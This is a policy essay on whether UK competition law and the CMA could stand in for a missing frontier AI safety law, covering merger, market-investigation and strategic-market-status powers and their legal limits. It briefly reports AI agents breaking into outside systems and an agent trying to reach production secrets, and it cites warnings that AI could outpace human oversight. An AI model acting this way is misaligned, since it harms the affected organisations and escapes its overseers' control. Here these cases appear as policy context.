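# Competition law as the UK's substitute for a frontier AI law

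## The missing frontier AI bill and the competition regulator

The United Kingdom has no law aimed at the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. The best known of these companies, called frontier developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many British laws, such as those on data protection and equality, apply to AI once somebody uses it. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some of the harms, that no single body co-ordinates them, and that the law mostly misses the firms that create the systems. Labour promised a statute for those firms in 2024, but ministers had not brought one to Parliament by the start of December 2026.

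The UK does have a regulator with binding powers over large technology companies, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It enforces competition and consumer law to keep markets working well for buyers. The CMA was not designed to keep AI safe, but frontier AI developers and the technology groups behind them do business in markets it oversees. How much of the missing law's work it could do depends on what that law was meant to achieve.

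### The bill that did not come

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, softened this to a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The list of bills that accompanied the speech did not include an AI bill.

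Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the planned frontier AI law would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and move the government's AI testing institute out of his department's direct control. Early in 2025 the government held the bill back, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By June 2025 Kyle preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting for a later session of Parliament. Copyright had already taken up much parliamentary time in the dispute between the Commons and the Lords over what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

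The parliamentary session that opened with the 2026 King's Speech has produced no frontier AI bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer said the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety. The peer attributed this to a fear of impeding growth, with Europe as the cautionary example. Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written by lawyers who had expected a dedicated bill back in 2024, reports no movement under him either.

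Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later told an audience at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that would surpass human abilities in every area). He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

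This is a weak argument. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating English law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which falls well short of a prohibition. Narayan himself says nobody can build frontier models in Britain, so a rule about training in Britain does not affect models that American and Chinese companies train at home and then offer to British users. For example, when the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK.

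Backbenchers have tried to legislate instead. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced a private member's bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligent systems, which it would define as systems capable of causing serious damage to the security of the UK. Its second reading in the Commons was scheduled for 13 November 2026. The government does not support the bill, and private members' bills seldom become law without such support.

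### The cyber security bill

Ministers have chosen to amend the *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, which was already going through Parliament and did not originally cover AI developers. They introduced it on 12 November 2025 to update 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and health, to protect their computer systems. Twelve regulators enforce those rules, each in its own sector, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*.

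That changed in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, broke into outside computers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* reports that OpenAI's models reached the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. Breese lists further reports of agents from American laboratories attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

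Narayan responded with a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said that ministers would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said the commitments included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that reporting duties might fall only on the victims, meaning the operators of essential services, and not on AI companies.

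A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a power to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, with the details to be settled through consultation and secondary legislation. Miller, an AI businessman, also treats it as a power to gather information in his comment piece *Cyber security*, and says it applies when the "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. He thinks this is too narrow. When one of his own company's agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, the defences stopped it, and the company would have had no duty to tell anybody because no incident followed.

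Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same amendment much more broadly. She says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. Under the bill's rules on suppliers, if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service and so come under the regulators' powers, wherever it is based.

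Both readings may be right, because a clause that leaves its detail to secondary legislation can be used modestly at first and still permit wider use. The government has not been forthcoming about which it has in mind. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would catch, he said he might have to write to her. Smith's comment piece is hostile to the clause, so its account of the powers is likely to be the widest available. Even so, the powers it describes concern network security and apply to a developer because someone important depends on its product. A developer whose model could help to design a pathogen would not obviously be covered on that ground.

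Smith also argues that the clause would reduce the UK's access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. This is weak evidence against the clause. The UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so the delays came from existing law or commercial choices. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU, which has an AI statute, is a better guide to how such a law affects access, but it also reflects other differences between the two markets.

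Peers added the clause to the bill, and MPs debated it in late November. The bill was not yet law at the start of December. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, says the government will pass the bill and table one more amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

### What the prime minister said on 30 November

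That statement from Downing Street followed Burnham's first appearance before the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair the Commons select committees. An attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said its speed and character suggested the attackers were using AI tools. He then read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the letter's central judgement, which the institute called highly uncertain, was that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The particular worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

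This was strong language for a prime minister, but the measures he proposed were mostly diplomatic. He set out four guardrails. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and governments should keep the technology out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". The Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV, says the compact would be signed at a summit in November 2027 and notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

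At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. He asked the companies to be transparent and work with AISI. Downing Street's account does not include a bill for frontier developers, so the government's position in December 2026 is, in effect, that the danger is serious, that the cyber bill will go through with its AI clause, and that rules for developers should come from international agreement, with the government relying on developers' goodwill until then.

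### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI has relied on developers' goodwill since the government founded it in 2023. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, publish research, advise ministers and are now drafting the standards that Burnham wants to take to the G20. It is well funded for a body of its kind. The Associated Press puts its American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. The Joint Committee on Human Rights states in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that AISI has no statutory power, that developers deal with it voluntarily, and that the regulators that do have powers cannot test an AI system before release or prevent its release.

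Developers have sometimes withheld consent to testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Within months, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the AI Safety Institute could not get access to some of them. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, records that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

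The other failure came when the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan announced in his October speech that AISI had resumed its work, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that this followed work with the developers and the US government. Testing may therefore need a foreign government's agreement as well as the developer's, and that government can change its mind. A British statute would not remove this problem, because a UK power to demand a model before its release could still conflict with an American instruction to withhold it. But it would give ministers a rule to enforce against companies that want to sell in Britain, which they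 do not have at present.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Its tests depend on companies letting its staff in, and companies have less reason to do that the more AISI looks like a regulator.

### Ten gaps

The fullest account of what a frontier AI law would have to contain comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne. Its inquiry opened on 13 October 2026. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's notice, describes the first session. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained that they had left over safety, and MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials.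 The committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (2026), HC 689, on 18 November.

The select committee's report lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. The explanations below also draw on the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, which summarises the report and its evidence.

1. Definitions of harm and risk thresholds. No rule fixes which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, so each developer applies a threshold of its own.
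2. Access to models. No public body has a statutory power to examine a model, which leaves AISI and other outside evaluators dependent on an invitation.
3. Independent verification. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they remain the judges of whether their own systems are safe.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment. A model can do damage before any customer sees it, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, and no British rule governs that period.
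5. Safety evidence before release. A developer does not have to produce an assessment, open to independent scrutiny, before it deploys a high-risk system.
6. Incident reporting. No general duty obliges developers to report serious AI incidents or near misses, and the existing arrangements are fragmented.
7. Power to stop. No authority can restrict or halt the development or deployment of an unsafe system.
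8. Irreversible release. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can copy and run it; after that nobody can reliably recall it.
9. Liability and redress. The law does not make clear who along the chain from developer to user answers for harm, or how an injured person obtains a remedy.
10. Whistleblowers. Contracts and money discourage staff from raising concerns, and the law protects too little those who do.

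The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce it. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and would answer to Parliament for this. AISI would supply the technical evidence. The regulator would have the power to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. By convention the government has two months to reply to a select committee, so its reply is due in January 2027.

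The ten gaps suit the question about the CMA well because they are specific, a parliamentary committee compiled them after hearing both the companies and their critics, and most of them name a power that some public body either has or lacks. Others would draw up a different list. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, is more concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's right to challenge automated decisions, and favours a single AI regulator.

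The government's present programme covers little of the list. On the narrow reading, the clause in the cyber bill helps with incident reporting, and only after a cyber incident. On Smith's reading, it would also reach the models themselves. Two of Burnham's four guardrails, on reporting and on checks by independent experts, match gaps that the committee identified, but he is seeking them through an international agreement that he hopes the G20 will sign in November 2027. The committee had anticipated this approach. It asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 within three months and said that the search for international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. But the committee also concedes that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, which is the best reason to doubt that safeguards at home would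 be enough.

### The Competition and Markets Authority

The CMA is the body that comes closest to having power over those firms. It began work in 2014 as a non-ministerial government department. Ministers appoint its board and send it a statement of their priorities, called the strategic steer, but do not decide its cases. It reports to Parliament, and companies can challenge its decisions before a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal. People look to it because it can already impose binding rules on the largest technology firms, under a 2024 statute among others, and because it can act against a company headquartered in California if that company affects UK markets. It has also been studying the makers of foundation models (the CMA's term for large AI models that others can adapt to many uses) since 2023. Politicians wanted it involved for reasons that had little to do with safety.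 In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that without action on competition a few technology firms could "rapidly consolidate control of a critical market and stifle new players". Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reports that the same committee thought government AI policy was already paying too much attention to safety.

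## The case that the CMA can stand in for a frontier AI law

Politicians, lawyers and the CMA itself have each argued that the CMA could do part of what a frontier AI law would do. Nobody prominent seems to argue that it could do everything, but the partial arguments can be combined into a reasonable case. The CMA's powers apply whatever technology a company uses and let it fine the largest firms billions of pounds, while a new statute would take years to pass and bring into force. In the meantime, the CMA could make frontier developers more open and easier to restrain. Companies that want to stay on good terms with it might also voluntarily do more than it can require.

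### Who holds which part

The idea that existing regulators should handle AI comes from the last Conservative government. It set out principles, the first of which was safety, and asked each regulator to apply them with the powers it already had. According to the law firm Debevoise's *The UK's Use of Competition and Consumer Laws to Regulate AI* (2024), the government wanted regulators to create new requirements only where they found a clear gap.

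Labour ministers have kept much of this. In a Lords debate on 4 June, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use because they understand the risks in their own sectors (Hansard, 2026). The government had written to 19 regulators in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI.

Two Conservative peers took a similar line. Lord Markham thought one AI regulator could not cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Lord Harper, a former minister, also opposed a single regulator, but he wanted a short Act that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt the AI principles. Harper's Act would give the CMA a new duty that could extend to safety, whereas under the government's policy it has to work with its existing duties.

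Lord Black of Brentwood, who chairs the News Media Association, came closest to naming the CMA as the answer. He said that some of the necessary law already existed and "simply needs to be enforced", and that the government should direct the CMA to encourage competition in digital markets. His main concern was AI companies' use of publishers' work, and he also called new legislation long overdue. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones thought the existing frameworks were not enough. He said that Amazon's cloud business remained outside the digital markets rules after years of investigation, and warned that the government's competition reform bill threatened the CMA's independence.

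### The CMA's principles for foundation models

The CMA opened a review of foundation models in May 2023 and published its first report that September. Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again* (2024) describes that report as cautious, emphasising a desire to "guide not force" the market. The CMA's tone had hardened by 11 April 2024, when it published its update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024). In a speech in Washington, *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell said her staff had begun the work curious and now had "real concerns".

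She described three risks. Companies that control computing power, data or expertise might deny them to challengers. Companies that already own popular products, such as search engines and office software, might steer customers towards their own AI. Partnerships could strengthen both kinds of power. The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

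The CMA proposed six principles in response. Access means that developers can keep getting the inputs they need, and diversity means that different models and types of model continue to exist. Choice means that customers can decide how to use them, and fair dealing rules out conduct such as anti-competitive bundling. Transparency gives people the right information about a model's risks and limitations, and accountability makes developers and deployers responsible for its outputs. The last two are closest to what a safety law would require, although Cardell presented them as protection against unfair treatment of consumers.

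The principles are voluntary. Cooley, another law firm, says in its note *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets* that it expects the CMA to use them as a yardstick when it reviews markets or takes enforcement action. Cardell pledged to use "all legal powers at our disposal" to make the technology deliver on its promise, but this pledge concerned competition and consumers. Asked about safety and security, she replied that these were outside the CMA's "direct remit", though connected with its work. For example, having multiple models with appropriate safeguards could help to limit the spread of harm when something goes wrong.

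Debevoise nevertheless argued in June 2024 that businesses faced a more immediate risk from existing, technology-neutral laws than from new AI statutes. This has been true in Britain, if only because Parliament has not since passed a statute for frontier developers.

### Agreements and abuse of dominance

Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between firms that prevent, restrict or distort competition in the UK. Chapter II prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, for example by refusing to supply a rival without good reason. Both prohibitions apply to every industry, and the CMA can enforce them without first designating a firm.

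Freshfields' *UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2025), a guide for the law firm's clients, explains that Chapter I now extends to agreements carried out abroad that are likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable" effect on trade in the UK. Two Californian developers that agreed to divide up customers worldwide, including British ones, could therefore break British law without signing or doing anything in Britain, and the same might be true of two that agreed to slow down AI development.

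These prohibitions do little to prevent harm in advance. The CMA has to find and prove an agreement or an abuse. A developer that trains a dangerous model on its own, and is not dominant in any market, breaches neither prohibition.

### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control works in advance, which makes it more promising. The CMA can block a deal, unwind it or attach conditions if it expects a substantial lessening of competition. A deal short of a takeover can qualify if it gives one company "material influence" over another, which Cooley says can come from a small minority stake, a right to seats on the board, or commercial and financial arrangements. An investment in a frontier developer that comes with a large cloud contract might qualify.

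The deal must also meet one of the thresholds, which the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* changed from 1 January 2025. According to Freshfields, the CMA can review a deal if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, up from £70 million. The older test, a 25% combined share of supply in the UK, remains. A new test requires one party, usually the buyer, to have at least a 33% share of some good or service in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million. The other party needs only a modest UK connection, for which a preparatory step such as obtaining a licence can be enough, even without UK sales. Deals in which each party has UK turnover below £10 million are exempt.

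The new test suits AI partnerships well, because the largest technology groups are likely to have a 33% share of the supply of some product or service, and the developers they invest in usually have some activity in Britain. Cardell also justified using merger control on the grounds that some partnerships were so complex and opaque that the CMA might not understand them without its merger powers. The CMA can therefore learn about a company by opening a review, even if it concludes that the deal falls outside the rules, as it did with Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral AI.

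### Market investigations

A market investigation is the broadest of the CMA's tools. It lets the regulator examine a whole market for any feature that prevents, restricts or distorts competition. If there is one, the CMA can impose remedies on every firm concerned, up to the sale of a business, without finding that anyone broke the law. No firm has to be dominant and there is no turnover threshold, so the CMA could look at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Its orders can bind foreign companies that carry on business in the UK.

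The 2024 Act made the tool more flexible. Freshfields notes that companies can offer binding commitments at any stage, that the CMA can test some remedies before settling on them, and that it can revise an ineffective remedy within ten years of its report, though not in the first two years. The firm wonders whether this amounts to a "quasi-regulatory framework". This flexibility appeals to anyone who wants the CMA to stand in for an AI regulator, since rules for frontier AI would need frequent revision. But every remedy has to address a competition problem that the investigation has found.

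### Strategic market status

Strategic market status (SMS) is the CMA's closest equivalent to a licence to regulate a company. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can designate a firm in respect of one digital activity after an investigation that normally takes no more than nine months. Designation lasts five years and does not imply wrongdoing. The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) describes designation as giving the CMA three sets of powers.

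The CMA can impose conduct requirements to promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Under Part 1 of the Act, these may oblige a firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle complaints effectively, give users clear and accurate information, and explain changes to the service in advance. They may also forbid conduct such as using data unfairly or restricting how rivals' products work with the firm's own. For example, a requirement on an AI assistant could make its developer tell users about a model's known weaknesses and give notice before replacing it.

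The case for relying on the CMA draws particular support from a clause that lets ministers change the list of permitted requirements by regulations, subject to a vote in each House. A government that wanted the CMA to require safety information from a designated developer could try to add that requirement to the list without a new bill. The requirement would still have to serve one of the three aims, and only "trust and transparency" looks at all likely to cover it.

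The other two powers concern market structure. The CMA can make a pro-competition intervention, ordering a firm to change its conduct or structure, after a separate investigation of up to nine months, or twelve if extended. A designated firm must also report some acquisitions before completing them, broadly when its stake passes 15%, 25% or 50%, the price is at least £25 million and the target has a UK connection.

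The process is slow by the standards of AI development. The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, after a nine-month investigation. ABC Money's *CMA analyses feedback on proposed Google search user choice requirement* (2026) dates the first conduct requirement to 3 June 2026, almost eight months later, so the whole process took nearly a year and a half. The CMA can save time by consulting on requirements while it is still consulting on the designation.

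### Information and fines

The CMA can compel companies to answer its questions, which AISI cannot do. Since 2025 it has also been able to send formal requests to businesses outside the UK that have a sufficient UK connection, and to demand data that a company stores in the cloud, according to Freshfields. Under the digital markets rules it can interview people, require compliance reports, and order a designated firm to perform a specified demonstration or test. The last power is the closest British law comes to compulsory testing of a frontier model, but the CMA may use it only for its work on digital markets. It could probably ask OpenAI to show how ChatGPT ranks products, but it would find it much harder to justify testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

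The maximum fines below come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table*, except the one for breaching the Competition Act prohibitions, which comes from Freshfields.

| What the firm has done | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Broken a Competition Act prohibition | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Broken a remedy in a merger, market or Competition Act case | 5% of worldwide turnover, with or without 5% of daily turnover for each day the breach lasts |
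| Broken an SMS conduct requirement | 10% of worldwide turnover, as a fixed sum |
| Broken a pro-competition order | 10% of worldwide turnover, with or without 5% of daily turnover for each day the breach lasts |
| Ignored or misled the CMA when it asked for information | 1% of worldwide turnover, with or without 5% of daily turnover for each day the breach lasts |

The CMA can also enforce consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken that law and to fine it up to 10% of turnover. A developer that misled British consumers about the safety of a product could face such a fine. This is one of the few ways the CMA could punish a false safety claim directly, but it would work only if the developer had made the claim to consumers.

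### Could the CMA designate OpenAI?

Of these tools, only SMS would let the CMA write continuing rules for a frontier developer. OpenAI is a good example for working through the SMS test because it does not belong to a larger technology group, whereas Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet.

The CMA would first have to choose a digital activity. The 2024 Act defines the term broadly, to cover any service a firm provides over the internet and anything else the firm does for the purposes of that service. The CMA could pick AI assistants, meaning ChatGPT, and argue that training the models behind ChatGPT belongs to the same activity. That would matter for safety because some of the gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found concern the period before release.

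The firm or its group must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide, or above £1 billion from UK users and customers. The Legal 500 reports that in its Microsoft decision the CMA converted $331.8 billion into £247.2 billion, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the thresholds are roughly $33.6 billion and $1.34 billion. Under the Act, the CMA uses turnover from the most recent 12 months it can estimate, or from the previous 12 months if that figure was higher.

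This rules out the "run rate" that fast-growing companies often quote, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's monthly revenue rose evenly from $1.5 billion to $4 billion over a year. Its run rate at the end would be $48 billion, well above the threshold, but its revenue for the year would be $33 billion, just below it. OpenAI's reported run rate therefore does not show whether the company qualifies, and the CMA would need to see the revenue it had booked.

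The UK threshold may matter more. It is one twenty-fifth of the worldwide one, so a company that makes more than 4% of its sales in Britain reaches it first. The turnover condition can only delay the designation of a fast-growing company, and ministers can lower both thresholds by regulations.

OpenAI easily meets the requirement for a UK link. It needs only to have a significant number of British users, to carry on business in the UK in relation to the activity, or to be likely to affect UK trade in an immediate, substantial and foreseeable way. Matthew Lesh's *Britain's competition watchdog takes aim at AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users worldwide, so a significant number of them must be in Britain.

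Strategic significance is not much harder to establish. The CMA has to find one of four things: that the firm has achieved significant size or scale in the activity, that many other businesses use the activity in their work, that the firm could extend its market power into other activities, or that it can substantially influence how other firms behave. OpenAI would very likely meet the first condition and probably the second.

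The case is harder to make on the remaining condition, substantial and entrenched market power. The CMA must look at least five years ahead and consider what would happen if it did not designate the firm. Lesh, a fellow of the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, argues that nobody can make that forecast for AI. Five years ago ChatGPT did not exist. Google's Gemini now has more than a billion monthly users, and in British workplaces Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT together have roughly as many users as Microsoft's Copilot. Lesh is arguing against regulating Microsoft and has good reason to stress how crowded the market is, but the existence of several large rivals is not in serious dispute.

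The CMA's own decisions also suggest that the digital markets rules are at present more likely to help OpenAI than to restrain it. The CMA left the Gemini assistant out of Google's search designation, but said it would keep that under review. It put Google's share of general search above 90% even after counting AI queries that draw on search results, so OpenAI is a challenger in that market. ABC Money lists OpenAI among the respondents to the CMA's plans for giving Google's users more choice.

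The Microsoft case offers a counter-argument. In October 2026 the CMA provisionally decided that Microsoft's power in business software was entrenched, and it was not persuaded that AI would erode that power within five years. So the CMA is willing to make five-year forecasts in a market that AI is changing. But it relied on the links between Microsoft's products, on bundling and discounts, and on sustained profits, and OpenAI has no Windows or Office to bundle ChatGPT with. The CMA would need other evidence that OpenAI's customers cannot easily leave, perhaps that an assistant is hard to replace once it has stored years of a person's work and connected to their accounts. This could become true, though the evidence today looks thin.

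Whether the CMA can use its strongest powers over a frontier developer therefore depends on entrenchment. While several companies compete hard to build the best model, none of them is likely to meet the test. A developer would meet it only after pulling so far ahead that rivals no longer threatened it, which might be too late for a rule meant to keep development safe.

Frontier models come within SMS when a designated company builds them into a product. Google's designation in search covers its AI Overviews and AI Mode. The proposed Microsoft designation covers the Copilot family, and the CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* page (2026). Conduct requirements could follow for these products, but they would not apply to ChatGPT or Claude as OpenAI and Anthropic sell them. A market investigation looks like the more realistic route for those.

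### The argument from leverage

A company's lawyers can apply the test above themselves and may still advise it to keep the CMA happy, so this part of the case does not depend on the CMA winning a legal argument. The regulator chooses many of its own cases. In the Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), Cardell tells peers that the CMA has far less discretion over mergers but "quite a bit of discretion" over where else to focus. A frontier developer that expects to need clearance for an investment, or fears a long market investigation, might give AISI early access to its models or report incidents to the government in the hope of more sympathetic treatment. Even the CMA's voluntary principles seem to have some influence, since Cooley advised AI companies to consult them when planning their commercial strategies.

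Supporters can point to two episodes. Black raised the first in the Lords. After the CMA imposed binding requirements on Google's search service, Google announced that it would give publishers more control over the use of their work worldwide, although the CMA could have required this only for the UK. The second concerns cloud computing. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reports that Amazon and Microsoft connected their data centres with rivals, starting with Google, and removed data transfer fees for customers who switch provider. They did so while the CMA kept a formal investigation under review. The CMA called these "material steps" and said there was more to come.

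Neither episode is strong evidence that leverage could produce safety measures. Google was responding to a binding order, and a single worldwide system may have been cheaper than a separate British one. In the cloud case, the European Union's Data Act phases out switching charges, so both companies had another reason to drop them. Most importantly, all these concessions concerned access, choice or price, which the CMA's powers are meant to address. A company can guess what the CMA might order on those subjects if talks fail, but it has much less reason to fear an order on safety.

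Better evidence would be a developer agreeing to a safety measure that the law did not require while the CMA had a decision pending about the developer. The measure should go further than what the developer did in countries without a similar case, and further than what rivals outside the CMA's scrutiny did. Letters or minutes linking the measure to the decision would help a lot, since developers also adopt safety measures for other reasons, such as reputation or pressure from Washington. It would also matter whether the developer kept the measure after the case closed. The CMA can enforce a promise it has accepted as a formal commitment, but a company can drop an informal one once it no longer needs the CMA's goodwill.

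The CMA's recent changes probably weaken this kind of pressure. Ministers gave it a new strategic steer in May 2025 that put growth first, and Cardell told the committee that it had reformed its work around pace, predictability, proportionality and process. Businesses had complained that uncertainty discouraged investment, but the pressure depends partly on that uncertainty, because a company that can predict what the CMA will do has less reason to offer more than the law requires.

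## The case that competition law cannot do a safety regulator's work

The CMA can use each of its powers only for the purpose Parliament attached to it, although a company may volunteer more to please the CMA. A company that objects to an order can ask a tribunal whether the CMA kept to that purpose. The purposes concern competition and the treatment of customers, so they cover some dangers from AI but not the ones that worry ministers most.

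### The purposes in the statutes

Section 25 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, the Act that created the CMA, gives it a general duty to seek to "promote competition, both within and outside the United Kingdom, for the benefit of consumers". The reference to consumers allows the CMA to consider more than the number of firms in a market, but the duty is still to benefit them by promoting competition. A measure that would help consumers but has nothing to do with competition needs another legal basis, such as consumer law.

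The tests for particular powers are narrower. In a merger case, the Enterprise Act 2002 lets the CMA object only to a "substantial lessening of competition". Suppose a cloud company wanted to buy a frontier developer and planned to dismiss its safety team. If the two firms did not compete, and the deal gave them no way to shut out rivals, the CMA would have to clear it, whatever it thought of the dismissals. Ministers can intervene in mergers on public interest grounds and can add new grounds, but the CMA can do neither.

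In a market investigation, the CMA must find what the Act calls an "adverse effect on competition". It may then act against that effect and any resulting harm to customers, which the Act defines as higher prices, lower quality, less choice or less innovation. The CMA can therefore act on an unsafe product only if weak competition is the reason it is unsafe. A schedule to the Act lists what the CMA's orders may cover, such as prices, terms of supply, agreements, the publication of information and the sale of businesses.

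The digital markets rules are more flexible, but a conduct requirement must still be a proportionate way to serve at least one of three objectives. Fair dealing means users are treated fairly and can deal with the firm on reasonable terms. Open choices means they can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other firms. Trust and transparency means they have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it.

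All three objectives protect the firm's users. Even if the CMA had designated OpenAI, a rule requiring the company to remove information about pathogens from ChatGPT would be hard to justify under these objectives, because few users need protection from that information when they deal with OpenAI.

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, has an explicit safety purpose. Andrew Breeze, who directs Ofcom's policy on online safety technology, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the Act's first page sets out the aim of making people's lives safer online. To that end, the Act requires platforms to assess risks and then reduce them. The digital markets rules that Parliament passed a year later have no safety purpose, and a company's lawyers would be sure to point this out.

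### How a court would treat a safety order

English courts require public bodies to use a power for the purpose Parliament intended. The leading case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), in which the minister refused to send milk producers' complaint about prices to a committee that existed to investigate such complaints. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act.

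A developer could make the same argument to the Competition Appeal Tribunal. In merger, market and digital markets cases, the tribunal applies the principles of judicial review. It checks whether the CMA stayed within its powers, followed a fair process and had a rational basis for its findings, rather than retaking the decision itself. The tribunal usually defers to the CMA on economic judgements, but much less on what the statute permits. If the CMA ordered a developer to test for dangerous abilities as a competition remedy, the developer would have a good chance of getting the order overturned.

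Cases with mixed motives are more difficult. In *R v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council* (1986), the authority had relied on its power to publish information when it paid for an advertising campaign, partly to inform the public and partly to turn opinion against government limits on local spending. The judge found the decision unlawful because the wish to persuade had materially influenced it.

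On that approach, the CMA could order outside audits of an AI assistant if it needed them to stop the developer favouring its own products, even if the audits also made the assistant safer. The order would be at risk if the CMA's papers showed that fear of biological weapons had shaped it. One test is whether the CMA would have made the same order without the safety concern.

A remedy with a proper purpose can also fail if the regulator has not weighed the harm it might do. In 2009 the tribunal sided with Tesco against the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's two predecessors, over a proposed competition test for planning permission for large grocery stores. Nobody doubted the test's purpose, but the Commission had not properly considered its possible harm. An AI developer could raise the same objection to expensive safety testing that did little for competition.

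No court has ruled on a CMA safety order against an AI developer, so this is a prediction from general principles. A tribunal might be more generous to the CMA than the older cases suggest, particularly after a serious incident. Still, a regulator that expected years of litigation would probably choose remedies it was confident it could defend.

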